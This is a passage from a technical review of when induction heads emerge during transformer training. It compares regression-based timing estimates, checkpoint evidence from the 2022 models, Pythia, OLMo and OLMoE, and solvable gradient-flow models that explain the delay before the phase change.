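The parameter count is also an awkward measure for the small models. In the 50-million model, the table that maps each of 50,257 tokens to a vector of width 768 has about 39 million parameters, while the two layers together have only about 14 million. The largest GPT-2-style model is about 21 times the size of the smallest if that table is excluded, but only 7 times if it is included. Aoyama and colleagues list a width of 1,024 for the 125-million model, which must be a slip, since 1,024 isn't divisible by the model's 12 heads and that width would give around 200 million parameters. The usual GPT-2 width of 768 gives the right total.

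The prefix-matching score is one of four measures they used to date emergence. Logit attribution measures how strongly a head's output raises the score of the correct token relative to the other tokens. The other two are calculated from the whole model's predictions on a repeated random sequence. They are accuracy, which is how often the model ranks the correct token first, and the correct token's average rank in the vocabulary.

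| Measure | Batch exponent | Context exponent | Size exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | −0.37 | −0.62 | −0.003 (−0.130 to 0.125) |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 | −0.007 (−0.137 to 0.123) |
| Accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.015 (−0.188 to 0.157) |
| Average rank | −0.49 | −0.47 | 0.130 (−0.068 to 0.327) |

(The exponents for batch and context come from the regressions without model size.)

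The intervals for the size exponent include zero under all four measures, and those for the batch exponent exclude both 0 and −1, so the main results don't depend on the measure. But the average rank gives a size exponent of 0.13, which would put the phase change 1.9 times later in the largest model than in the smallest, or 5 times later at the upper end of the interval. The average rank is also the noisiest of the four measures and predicts worst in cross-validation. A weak delay in large models could easily go undetected in these data, more easily in the behaviour of the whole model than in the attention of its best induction head.

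### Two worked predictions

The formula can be applied to models whose batch size and context length are known. The following numbers are arithmetic on the published coefficients.

For Pythia, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. Then B^0.63 is 78.8, C^0.38 is 18.1, and

574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens,

or about 390 updates. This is no test of the formula, because the six Pythia models helped to determine it.

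For the small models of 2022, C = 8,192 and a million tokens per update makes B about 128. Then B^0.63 is 21.3, C^0.38 is 30.7, and

574,000 × 21.3 × 30.7 ≈ 0.37 billion tokens,

or about 360 updates. These models played no part in the fit, and the prediction misses. Against the two windows that Olsson and colleagues give, 1 to 3 billion and 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the formula is too early by a factor of nearly 3 at the very least, and perhaps of 7.

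Comparing different events explains only a small part of the gap. The formula estimates when the prefix-matching score starts to rise, while the 2022 windows cover the whole change, but even the earlier window starts at 1 billion tokens. The regression for accuracy, which changes later than the heads do, gives 0.54 billion tokens for the same settings.

The long warm-up of the 2022 models probably matters more. It lasted about 1,430 updates, so if the learning rate rose linearly, it had reached only a quarter of its peak after 360 updates. The GPT-2-style models used to derive the formula had finished their warm-up by 10 million tokens. If 360 updates are needed at the full rate, the earlier equation gives U = √(2 × 1,430 × 360) ≈ 1,010 updates, or 1.06 billion tokens, which already reaches the edge of the observed range.

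The flattening at long contexts also raises the predicted token count. The formula extrapolates from contexts of at most 2,048 tokens to 8,192 and assumes that the gain continues at the average rate. Starting instead from the 970 updates measured at batch 128 and context 1,024, and applying the weaker exponent of −0.16 found between 1,024 and 2,048, gives about 700 updates, or 0.73 billion tokens. The warm-up correction raises this to about 1.5 billion, so the two modest corrections together bring the prediction inside the range of 1 to 3 billion. They are less convincing because they were made after the answer was known, and the warm-up correction treats Adam as plain gradient descent.

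The two studies still differ in data and architecture. Half of the small 2022 models have no perceptron layers, and they trained on a different mixture of text, which may have contained more or less repetition. Peak learning rate also matters, but the formula has no term for it. All the GPT-2-style runs used 0.0005, so the constant of 574,000 includes the effect of that choice. Under plain gradient descent, a model with half the learning rate would need twice as many updates. The studies also share no context length at which their dates could be compared directly. Every 2022 model used 8,192 tokens, twice the longest context that Aoyama and colleagues tried, which was in a side experiment on final loss.

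## The timing in Pythia, OLMo and other later model families

Testing the 2022 result on other models requires checkpoints from the first few billion training tokens, which few developers publish. When Aoyama and colleagues looked for public models to add to their own, they judged Pythia the only family whose checkpoints start early enough. Later work has also estimated when two models from the OLMo project develop induction heads. They seem to do so about ten times later than Pythia, but most of that gap comes from the choice of checkpoints.

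### What the Pythia checkpoints can resolve

Pythia is a set of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which EleutherAI released for studying training. All sizes use the same training recipe, with 143,000 updates of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total. Depth and width increased together in the full-scale 2022 models, but in Pythia a wider model can have fewer layers. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion-parameter model is twice as wide and has 16.

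*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes the 154 checkpoints available for every Pythia model. Eleven come from updates 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. The other 143 are 1,000 updates apart, starting at update 1,000. Around the phase change, this gives checkpoints at 0.54, 1.07, 2.10, 4.19 and 6.29 billion tokens. Because there is no checkpoint between 1.07 and 2.10 billion, a model that changes at 1.1 billion tokens looks the same as one that changes at 2 billion. Snapshots of the full-scale 2022 models were also a factor of 2 apart.

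### Induction heads across the Pythia sizes

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) covers the widest range of sizes, with seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt scored each head on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens, a method similar to the prefix-matching score, and averaged the scores of the top 2% of heads in each model. At every size, this average rises sharply at around update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and then levels off or declines slightly.

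An average over 2% of the heads covers about one head in the smallest model, which has 48, and about 20 in the largest, which has 1,024. About 20 heads must therefore form before the largest model's average is high. If anything, this should make large models look later, but they don't. However, Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints for the whole of training, which is too few to reveal a delay of less than a factor of 2.

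Yin and Steinhardt also found that function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task a prompt demonstrates, appear at around update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many of them start out as induction heads. When they disabled heads in trained models, the function-vector heads mattered most for learning a task from examples in the prompt, especially in large models. Induction heads mattered more for the 2022 in-context learning score, at least in models above 345 million parameters. The phase change at 2 billion tokens therefore marks when that score jumps. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples starts to improve at about the same time but keeps rising long afterwards.

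Tigges and colleagues studied induction heads through tasks, such as completing a sentence about a war that began in 1732 with a plausible end year. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched each checkpoint for the task's circuit, the smallest part of the model that reproduces at least 80% of its performance on the task. They then added up how strongly the circuit's attention heads behaved like induction heads. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, and the models became able to complete the years immediately afterward.

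This method could miss early induction heads because it counts only heads in the circuit, and Tigges and colleagues note that a circuit found before the model can do the task is generally meaningless. Their task scores, which cover models up to 12 billion parameters, suggest that size may affect how quickly models learn related tasks. One task, picking the right one of two names, involves induction heads and several other kinds of head. Models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion models learned it about as slowly as the 160-million one.

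Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the first checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score exceeds a fixed threshold. For the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, this was the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens. They also examined the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, so the score crosses the threshold between the two.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured the 1-billion model on random 256-token sequences in which a token A recurs after an earlier pair A B. Xu defines a head's selectivity as its attention to B divided by its attention to a typical other position, and counts heads with a selectivity above 50 as induction heads. If the comparison is with the average of all other positions, a selectivity of 50 means that about a sixth of the head's attention goes to B.

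| Update | Training tokens | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 billion | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 125 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 172 |
| 10,000 | 20.97 billion | 151 |

The values are for the head that is strongest at the end of training, except at update 1,000, where Xu gives the highest value of any head. The preference for B is already visible at 1.07 billion tokens and very strong at 2.10 billion. This also fits the Georgetown regression's estimate of 0.8 billion tokens for the start of the rise.

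So four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, cross their thresholds in the same gap. If the time of the phase change grows as size^θ, as in the calculation for the 2022 models, the limit on θ is

ln(2.10/1.07) / ln(1,000/70) ≈ 0.25.

Yin and Steinhardt's coarser dates suggest, but don't establish, that the models up to 6.9 billion parameters also change in that gap. If they do, the limit falls to about 0.15. The Pythia models support the 2022 result at a similar precision, and they come from another laboratory.

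### The late dates for OLMo and OLMoE

Xu compared Pythia 1B with two newer models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMo 1B is an ordinary transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of its 64 expert networks, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. For each model, Xu examined up to ten checkpoints and took the first with at least three heads above a selectivity of 50. That checkpoint came after about 6 billion tokens for Pythia 1B, 23 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE.

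The Pythia date can mislead because Xu's main sample skips from update 512 to update 3,000, so any change between them is dated to 6.3 billion tokens. The selectivity of 125 at update 1,000 comes from a separate noise check in the same paper. It shows that at least one head had passed the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the reported figure, but not whether three heads had.

The earliest published OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. At least five heads already pass the threshold there, more than the criterion requires, so the induction heads could have formed well before that point or shortly before it.

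The timing is harder to determine in OLMo, which Xu sampled at 2, 10, 23 and 52 billion tokens and at wider intervals after that. The estimate of 23 billion tokens depends on requiring three heads to pass the threshold, and the model has only three such heads at the end of training. Two of those three pass it by 10 billion tokens.

Xu gives conflicting dates for OLMo's first induction head. A table of how many final heads each checkpoint contains puts it at 2 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint, but the text says that induction appears at about 10 billion. Xu also reports that the heads present at formation make up a third of the combined set of formation and final heads, which fits one head out of three and so favours the earlier date. But the same table lists a Pythia head at 0.5 billion tokens, when the strongest final head shows no preference for B and Xu's text reports no induction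 head yet. The table may therefore contain errors or heads that passed the threshold by chance. OLMo had induction heads by 10 billion tokens and possibly by 2 billion.

Batch size is unlikely to have caused a tenfold delay. Dividing Xu's token counts by the number of updates gives 2.1 million tokens per update for OLMo, the same as for Pythia, and 4.2 million for OLMoE. For OLMoE, the Georgetown regression would predict a phase change somewhat later than Pythia's, but still far earlier than 20 billion tokens.

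The training data could have caused a real delay in OLMo. According to Xu, both OLMo models trained on DCLM, a web-text collection, while Pythia trained on the Pile, which mixes many kinds of text. Aoyama and colleagues compared four corpora and found that the Pile has the most repetition, but DCLM wasn't one of the four. Each model was also trained only once, and the models differ in more than their data. Xu's measurements are compatible with anything from no delay to a phase change about nine times later in OLMo than in Pythia.

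Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because its earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens by their count, probably comes after the phase change. Xu lists the first checkpoint of OLMo 1B at 2 billion. Both figures are for update 1,000, so they imply different numbers of tokens per update and may describe different OLMo releases. If OLMo followed Pythia's timing, a checkpoint at 2 billion tokens would fall at the very end of the change, and one at 4 billion would come after it. Aoyama and colleagues say OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. If this holds for OLMo 1B, measuring prefix matching at updates 1,000 to 5,000 would show whether its heads were still forming after 2 billion tokens.

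Xu's results also show that the heads that perform induction change during training, so tracing only the final heads backwards would give a date that is far too late. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens have selectivities of 165 and 156, which fall to 3 and 1 by the end of training, and the last of the final heads doesn't pass the threshold until 1,677 billion tokens. One of Pythia 1B's final induction heads is absent when the others form and later reaches a selectivity of 113. Using the best head at each checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues do, avoids this dating error.

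Another abrupt change in attention comes later and is easy to confuse with the induction-head phase change. Many heads in trained models become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text. In OLMo 1B, the share of such heads jumps from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion training tokens. The share rises more gradually in OLMoE and Pythia. The timing of attention sinks is not evidence of when induction heads form.

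### Small models that change at 64 million tokens

Aoyama and Wilcox found a much earlier phase change while studying how people read. People tend to take longer to read a word when a language model assigns it a lower probability. This correspondence strengthens early in a model's training, peaks, and then weakens. Oh and Schuler (2023) had placed the peak at about 2 billion training tokens for all Pythia sizes. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the peak comes with the phase change, and that it falls at 2 billion tokens only because of how Pythia was trained.

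To separate the two explanations, they trained GPT-2-style models with at most two layers and various batch sizes. They saved checkpoints at doubling intervals from 0.5 to 256 million tokens, then every half billion up to 10 billion. Using the same threshold rule as for Pythia, they put the small models' phase change at 64 million tokens. Given the gaps between checkpoints, the models actually crossed the threshold between 32 and 64 million tokens, and Pythia did so between 1.07 and 2.10 billion, so Pythia needed 17 to 66 times as many tokens.

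In three of the four collections of reading times, the peak also moved with the phase change, staying close to it even though its position in tokens varied widely. The early timing is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the prefix-matching score. The exception was MECO, which had known errors, some of which Aoyama and Wilcox had corrected.

Batch size can account for a difference this large. The small models in their later experiments used 4 sequences per update, against Pythia's 1,024. If the models that changed at 64 million tokens used 4 as well, the batch exponent from the Georgetown regression predicts that Pythia needs

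(1,024/4)^0.63 ≈ 33

times as many tokens. This is only a consistency check, because the regression included the Pythia models and the families also differ in data and perhaps in context length. Aoyama and Wilcox themselves list Pythia's batch size as 2,048 sequences, but that number is its context length. A batch of 1,024 matches the 2.1 million tokens per update that Tigges and colleagues give.

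They also considered BLOOM, another open model with published checkpoints, and left it out because its checkpoints probably begin after the phase change.

### The families compared

The table lists these dates with the 2022 results of Olsson and colleagues and the dated runs of Aoyama and colleagues. The last column gives the gap between consecutive measurements near the change, which limits how precisely anyone can date it.

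| Family | Parameters | Tokens per update | Induction heads appear at | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2022 models | up to 42 million | 1 million | 1 to 3 billion or 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 0.05 billion tokens |
| Full-scale 2022 models | 13 million to 13 billion | 1 million, later more in the two largest | about 1 to 5 billion | factor of 2 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 2.1 million | 1.07 to 2.10 billion up to 1 billion parameters, about 2 billion above | factor of 2 |
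| GPT-2 style, Aoyama and Wilcox | at most two layers | varied | 32 to 64 million | factor of 2 |
| GPT-2 style, Aoyama and colleagues, six settings | 50 million | 1,024 to 524,288 | 21 to 426 million | 10 to 100 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | 2.1 million | by 10 billion, possibly by 2 billion | samples at 2, 10 and 23 billion |
| OLMoE | 7 billion, 1 billion active | 4.2 million | before 20 billion | first checkpoint at 20 billion |

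Within the 2022 family and within Pythia, models of very different sizes go through the phase change at about the same number of training tokens, although checkpoints a factor of 2 apart could hide smaller differences. Between families, that number differs by up to a factor of 100. OLMo and OLMoE add almost nothing to either comparison until someone measures earlier checkpoints.

The agreement between Pythia and the 2022 models, which Tigges and colleagues describe as a replication, is weaker evidence for a universal token count for the phase change than it looks, because both laboratories trained with one or two million tokens per update. Models trained with far fewer tokens per update went through it after far fewer total tokens.

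Mixing the families could make the timing seem to depend on model size when it does not. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, goes through the phase change between 1 and 2 billion tokens, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model does so at about 2 billion. A 50-million-parameter model from another family, trained with 1,024 tokens per update, changes at 21 million tokens. Comparing it only with the 6.9-billion-parameter model would make the time look nearly proportional to size, because the larger model has 138 times as many parameters and takes roughly 100 times as many tokens.

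## How solvable attention models produce a delay, and how long it lasts

Transformers train for hundreds or thousands of updates before induction heads appear. Solvable models reproduce this delay with gradient flow alone. The induction circuit has several parts, and each part lowers the loss only if the others already work. At the start of training none of them works, so the gradient on every part is tiny.

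### Why a circuit with several parts forms late

The effect doesn't need attention. Suppose a model's output is the product P = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₘ of m parameters and the correct output is 1, so that the loss is L = (1 − P)²/2. Gradient flow then changes the first parameter at the rate

dx₁/dt = (1 − P) × x₂ × … × xₘ,

and the others in the same way, so each part grows in proportion to the product of the other parts. If all m parts start at the same small size ε, they stay equal. While P is small, their common value x obeys

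dx/dt = x^(m−1).

A single part grows at a rate of 1 and has nothing to wait for. Two parts give dx/dt = x, the exponential growth that served earlier as the simplest example of a plateau, and they reach 1 after ln(1/ε) units of time. Three or more parts start far more slowly, because the growth rate is then a square or a higher power of a small number. Their wait is

(ε^(2−m) − 1)/(m − 2).

| Number of parts | Growth rate | Wait | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
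|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | ln(1/ε) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | x² | 1/ε − 1 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | x³ | (1/ε² − 1)/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

These figures leave out the factor (1 − P), which matters only near the end. With it included, the product reaches one half at almost exactly the times in the ε = 0.01 column.

The delay therefore depends only weakly on the starting size ε for a two-part circuit, but strongly for circuits with more parts. Making ε ten times smaller makes the delay ten times as long for a three-part circuit and a hundred times as long for a four-part circuit. The delay also depends on how many parts have yet to form: if one part of a three-part circuit already has the value 1, the other two behave like a two-part circuit and need 4.6 units instead of 99.

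The output barely changes during the wait. If three parts start at 0.01, each has grown to 0.1 after 90 of the 99 time units, but their product is only 0.001. If the parts start at exactly zero, every gradient is zero and the parts never change.

### The item–label model

Muşat and colleagues analyse a circuit with three parts that does start from exactly zero and still forms. Their sequences hold K item–label pairs and end with the item whose label the model must give. With K = 3, a sequence might be

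item 1, label 1, item 2, label 2, item 3, label 3, item 2 → label 2.

Items and labels are random vectors with D entries, drawn anew for each sequence, so the model cannot memorize pairs and must look up the answer in the context. Each item also has a random position vector. Its label has the same position vector with the two halves swapped, so a head must learn this swap to connect a label with its item. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label at the last position.

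They first found the circuit in the weights of a transformer with a width of 2,048, trained on eight pairs. For the proofs, they simplified the architecture. Each layer has one head, a single matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, and the head copies whatever it attends to without transforming it. Each layer appends its output to the vector instead of adding it, which keeps the outputs of different layers apart, as a very wide residual stream would. A linear layer then produces the answer. The simplified model has 28D² parameters, about 29,000 at D = 32.

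A symmetry argument reduces these parameters to 19 numbers. Suppose we apply the same rotation or reflection E to every item and label. If the data are isotropic, meaning that their distribution is the same in every direction, the transformed sequences are as likely as the originals, so the average gradient cannot change. A direct calculation shows that the transformation turns a block G of the average gradient into EᵀGE, so G = EᵀGE must hold for every E. Reflecting one coordinate flips the sign of the off-diagonal entries in its row and column, so those entries must be zero. Exchanging two coordinates exchanges the corresponding diagonal entries, so all diagonal entries must be equal. Each block is therefore a single number times the identity matrix.

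Position vectors have slightly less symmetry, because a rotation must preserve the link between an item's position vector and its label's, so their blocks have two numbers each. Blocks that mix content with position are zero, since flipping the sign of all position vectors doesn't change the content. This leaves 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. The weights start at zero, which has this form, and so does every gradient. Training therefore stays within these 19 directions, however large D and K are.

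Only three of the 19 numbers grow large in experiments, and these describe the induction circuit. α is the strength of each label's attention to its item in the first layer, β is the strength of the query's attention to the matching label in the second layer, and γ is the strength of the output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in almost the same way but slightly sooner. Gautam Reddy had earlier proposed a model of induction heads with three corresponding parameters, which he chose by hand.

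The proof about timing takes the restriction to three parameters as an assumption. Its full list of assumptions is:

- All weights start at exactly zero.
- Training follows gradient flow on the population loss.
- Items, labels and position vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, which requires D to be at least 2K.
- Only α, β and γ can change.
- The query always repeats the item of the last pair.
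- No position attends to itself, unlike in standard transformers.

The result about 19 directions needs less: the zero start, the population loss and isotropic data.

### Why the output part forms first

Under the timing assumptions, the whole model comes down to two attention weights. In the first layer, the last label gives a share h of its attention to its own item. In the second layer, the query gives a share A of its attention to the last label, which is the correct answer. Softmax, the function that converts attention scores into weights, makes these shares

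h = e^α/(e^α + 2K − 2),

A = s/(s + 2K − 1), with s = e^(βh).

The output is γ times the weighted average of everything the query attends to, and the loss is

L = (1 − γA)² + γ²(1 − A)²/(2K − 1).

The first term measures how much of the correct label is missing from the output, and the second measures how much of the other 2K − 1 vectors the output contains. The dimension D does not appear in the expression.

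This circuit can leave zero, unlike a pure product, because an untrained attention head doesn't output zero. Its scores are all equal, so it averages all the positions it can attend to, and that average contains a small amount of the right answer. At the start, A = 1/(2K).

That small amount is enough to train γ. With α and β still at zero, γ obeys

dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/K

and passes 1/2 after 0.69K units of time. The model has then learned to output roughly the average of the context. This is a poor guess, which lowers the loss only from 1 to about 1 − 1/(2K), or by half a percent when K = 100.

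Next comes β. Raising β helps only to the extent that the last label's vector contains the queried item, and an untrained first layer puts just 1/(2K − 1) of that item there. The benefit also scales with the attention that the label already receives, which is 1/(2K). Two factors of about 1/(2K), and a factor of 2 from the squared loss, give

dβ/dt ≈ γ/(2K²).

The first layer's parameter α is useless until the second layer makes use of what the first layer retrieves, so its growth is proportional to β:

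dα/dt ≈ β × dβ/dt.

So α stays close to β²/2 and lags behind β. But a larger α raises h by a factor of e^α, which speeds up β, and a larger β in turn speeds up α, until the circuit is complete.

Muşat and colleagues define the emergence of a parameter as the first time it exceeds 1/2. They prove that γ emerges first, after a time of order K, then β and finally α, both after a time of order K². The theorem gives only orders of growth, but for large K the coefficients can be derived from their equations. The last column below is for K = 100 at a learning rate of 1.

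| Event | Time for large K | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches 1/2 | 0.69K | 69 |
| β reaches 1/2 | 0.96K² | 9,700 |
| α reaches 1/2 | 1.7K² | 17,200 |
| Loss falls to half its starting value | 2.5K² | about 25,000 |

In the last row, the circuit emerges by the theorem's definition well before it does anything useful. With K = 100 and α at 1/2, the query still spreads its attention almost evenly and gives the correct label 0.504% of it, against 0.500% at the start. The loss stays near its plateau for about another 7,600 units, then falls within about a hundred. Both times grow with the square of K, so the choice of definition does not affect the scaling law. It would matter when comparing the theory with a measured emergence point, because attention scores and loss would give different times.

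Muşat and colleagues checked the scaling by training the three-parameter model at different values of K, and the times agreed with the theorem. They lowered the threshold for α and β from 0.5 to 0.1 to separate the two more clearly. These runs kept the orthonormal inputs, the zero initialization and the query on the last pair, so they confirm the algebra but don't test whether the scaling holds without those assumptions.

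The assumption about the query probably affects the result somewhat. An untrained label spreads its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The first label has only its own item before it, so it retrieves that item completely, while the hundredth label retrieves 1/199 of its own. The average share over 100 pairs is about 3.3%, compared with 0.5% for the last pair. A model that has to answer queries about any pair therefore gets a stronger early signal for β, by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of K. The delay would still grow steeply with K, but perhaps a little more slowly than K².

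### A model that learns a simpler rule first

Ordinary text contains many patterns that a model can learn without induction heads, whereas the item–label task has only one crude substitute for them, the average of the context. Another solvable model, the 4-gram model, includes a more useful alternative. Its tokens are C random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model has to output two quantities. The 4-gram component copies the token a fixed few places back, which the model can find by position alone. The induction component is a weighted average of the context that gives more weight to tokens whose preceding token matches the current one. The 4-gram component has R times the weight of the induction component.

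The transformer has one head in its first layer and two in its second. Its six parameters all start at the same small positive value ε. Gradient flow first trains only the first layer's single parameter, which turns that head into a previous-token head. The first layer then stays fixed while the second trains. One second-layer head attends based only on position. The other matches content, with a strength equal to the product of a query weight and a key weight. These two weights start equal and stay equal to each other, and v denotes their shared value.

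Training the second layer goes through four phases:

1. Partial learning: the position-only head removes at least 99% of the 4-gram error in a time that doesn't grow with C. At least 99% of the induction error is still there.
2. Plateau: v grows exponentially from ε, but it is so small that the induction error hardly changes.
3. Emergence: the induction error drops from 99% to 1% of its plateau value.
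4. Convergence: both errors shrink towards zero.

The order comes from a difference between fast and slow parameters. The position-only head depends on its parameter linearly, so its gradient is sizeable from the start. The matching head depends on the product v × v, so the gradient on v is proportional to v itself. This is the two-part circuit again, with the growth law dv/dt = g × v and a plateau of about ln(1/ε)/g. The growth rate g is of order

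w²/((1 + R)² × C),

where w sets how sharply the target distinguishes matching tokens from others. The plateau therefore lasts for a time of order

(1 + R)² × C × ln(1/ε)/w².

The plateau lengthens with the context length C because an untrained head averages over about C positions, which dilutes the signal from any one of them. The factor (1 + R)² arises because the induction component is a small share of the target and the head's output weight matches that share, so the gradient is weakened twice. Doubling the context doubles the plateau, and so does lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001. Raising R from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long.

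The formula holds only up to a constant factor, when ε is small and C is large. It gives the same order for the end of the plateau as for the end of the emergence phase, so it doesn't prove that the emergence is quick. The exponential growth suggests that the emergence is quick when ε is very small, because v takes ln(1/ε)/g to grow from ε to a useful size, while the error drops in a fixed multiple of 1/g.

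The delay scales differently with context length in the two models because of the first layer. In the 4-gram model, the previous-token head is already complete when the delay begins. Applying the same assumption to the equations of Muşat and colleagues means setting h, the label's attention to its own item, to 1 instead of 1/(2K − 1). The initial growth rate of β then rises from γ/(2K²) to about γ/K, and the delay shrinks from order K² to order K. So one of the two powers of K in the item–label model arises because the second layer has to develop while the first is still untrained.

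| | Item–label model | 4-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay grows with | K² | C × ln(1/ε) |
| Starting weights | exactly zero | small positive value ε |
| First layer | trains together with the second | complete beforehand |
| Learned before the induction head | average of the context | copying from a fixed distance |

### Why training in stages gives an order but no date

Several other proofs analyze models whose layers are trained one after another. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses sequences of characters in which most characters follow fixed bigram statistics, meaning that each character's probability depends on the one before it. These probabilities are estimated from Shakespeare. A few trigger characters are instead always followed by the same output character within a sequence, but that output character changes from one sequence to the next. A two-layer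 transformer predicted the output characters after their first occurrence with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

They then froze the embeddings and several weight matrices of the two-layer model at random values, to follow the remaining ones individually. The model first learned the fixed bigrams. The induction head formed later, from the top down. The model learned the output associations while attention was nearly uniform, and then the attention heads learned where to attend. This matches the order γ, β, α in the item–label model. Their theory shows that a few gradient steps on the population loss, from the top layer down, can recover the circuit. Muşat and colleagues count three steps and describe the procedure as a staged learning algorithm. This does not imply that ordinary training would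 take three updates.

Other staged proofs use Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token's probabilities depend only on one or a few earlier tokens. Each training sequence has its own probabilities, so the model must estimate them from the context by finding earlier places with the same preceding tokens. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer learns to do this when each token depends on at most one earlier token. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to several earlier tokens. Its transformer also has a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers to select the relevant tokens.

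In their proof, Chen and colleagues train the model in three stages, updating one component at a time. They train the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer, which learns to copy the selected tokens, and finally the single weight of the second attention layer. This is nearly the reverse of the top-down order that Bietti and colleagues observed, but the two results don't contradict each other because Chen and colleagues chose their order to make the analysis easier. They also chose starting values that make this order work. The second attention layer starts with a very small positive weight, and each first-layer head starts out biased toward a different position.

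In the item–label model, training the first layer alone would leave it unchanged, because the growth rate of α is proportional to β, which starts at zero. Starting the later layer with a small positive weight avoids this problem, but the order of learning then depends partly on the starting conditions and the schedule.

For a related reason, such proofs cannot predict when the phase change will occur. They measure time separately in each stage, and the theorist decides when one stage ends and the next begins. In the second stage of Chen and colleagues' proof, the remaining error of the copying heads shrinks as a power of time and never reaches zero, so the length of the stage depends on how much error one accepts. The total time across stages depends on these choices. It also leaves out the overlap in ordinary training, where α begins to grow long before β has finished. The comparison between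 the item–label and 4-gram models shows how much this can matter, since completing one layer in advance removed a whole power of the context length.

Lu, Lu and Nowicki (2024), in *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning*, raise the same objection to Chen and colleagues' proof for Markov chains that depend on several earlier tokens. They call it unrealistic to finish training each block before switching to the next, and attribute the choice solely to theoretical convenience. Chen and colleagues report similar convergence in experiments that train all components at once. This supports the circuit their proof derives, but doesn't show how long the circuit takes to form.

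*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) followed transformers through ordinary training on Markov chains. The models began with uniform guesses, moved on to predicting from how often each token had occurred in the context, and then switched rapidly to the correct rule, which uses the preceding token. Edelman et al. found evidence that the intermediate rule may delay the correct one. The 4-gram model learns in a similar sequence, but its simpler rule doesn't itself cause the delay, because the two second-layer heads learn independently. The delay comes from the small size of v and the small weight of the induction component.

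### What the models predict

The predictions below are in terms of gradient-flow time. The same dependence holds for the number of updates under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

- A longer context delays the phase change. The time grows with the square of the context length in the item–label model and in proportion to it in the 4-gram model. Muşat and colleagues suggest that repetition could shorten the delay, because clusters of the same item bring its occurrences closer together and reduce the effective context length.
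- Width has no effect in the item–label model once D is at least 2K, since the loss depends only on K and the three parameters. The 4-gram model has no width to vary. Width could still matter indirectly if it changes the starting size of the weights. That effect would be logarithmic for a circuit with two missing parts and much larger for a circuit with three or more.
- Depth beyond two layers should not delay the phase change, because further layers add no parts that the induction circuit needs. This follows from the product argument only, since none of these models has more than two attention layers. A model with one ordinary attention layer should never go through the phase change.
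- The change should be abrupt compared with the wait before it. In the item–label model with K = 100, the loss falls within about a hundred units of time after a plateau of nearly 25,000, and the contrast grows with K. In the 4-gram model, the plateau exceeds the drop by a factor that grows only with ln(1/ε), so a tenfold smaller starting value makes the change just slightly sharper.

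## Context length and repetition in the data

In the item–label model of Muşat and colleagues, the delay before induction heads form grows with the square of the number of pairs, so doubling the context should quadruple the delay. Experiments on a similar synthetic task come close to this prediction. However, language models trained on ordinary text mostly form induction heads after fewer updates when the context is longer.

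### Learning to attend to one token

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analyse a task that needs only one attention pattern. Each sequence contains T random vectors with d entries each, and the model has to output the result of applying a fixed linear transformation W* to the last vector. It has to learn both W* and which position to attend to. Attention is sparse when a head puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, as both heads of the induction circuit do.

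Their toy model has one attention score per position, which doesn't depend on what the tokens contain, and a matrix W that transforms the weighted average. Everything starts at zero, and training follows gradient flow on the population loss. Two numbers then describe the whole process. One is w, the progress of W towards W*, and the other is Δa, the lead of the last token's score over the other scores. During the plateau,

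dw/dt ≈ α/√d,

dΔa/dt ≈ α × w/√d,

where α ≈ e^Δa/T is the attention on the last token. At the start, α is only 1/T, so w grows slowly. Δa cannot grow until w has, just as the output part forms first in the item–label model. After that, each speeds up the other.

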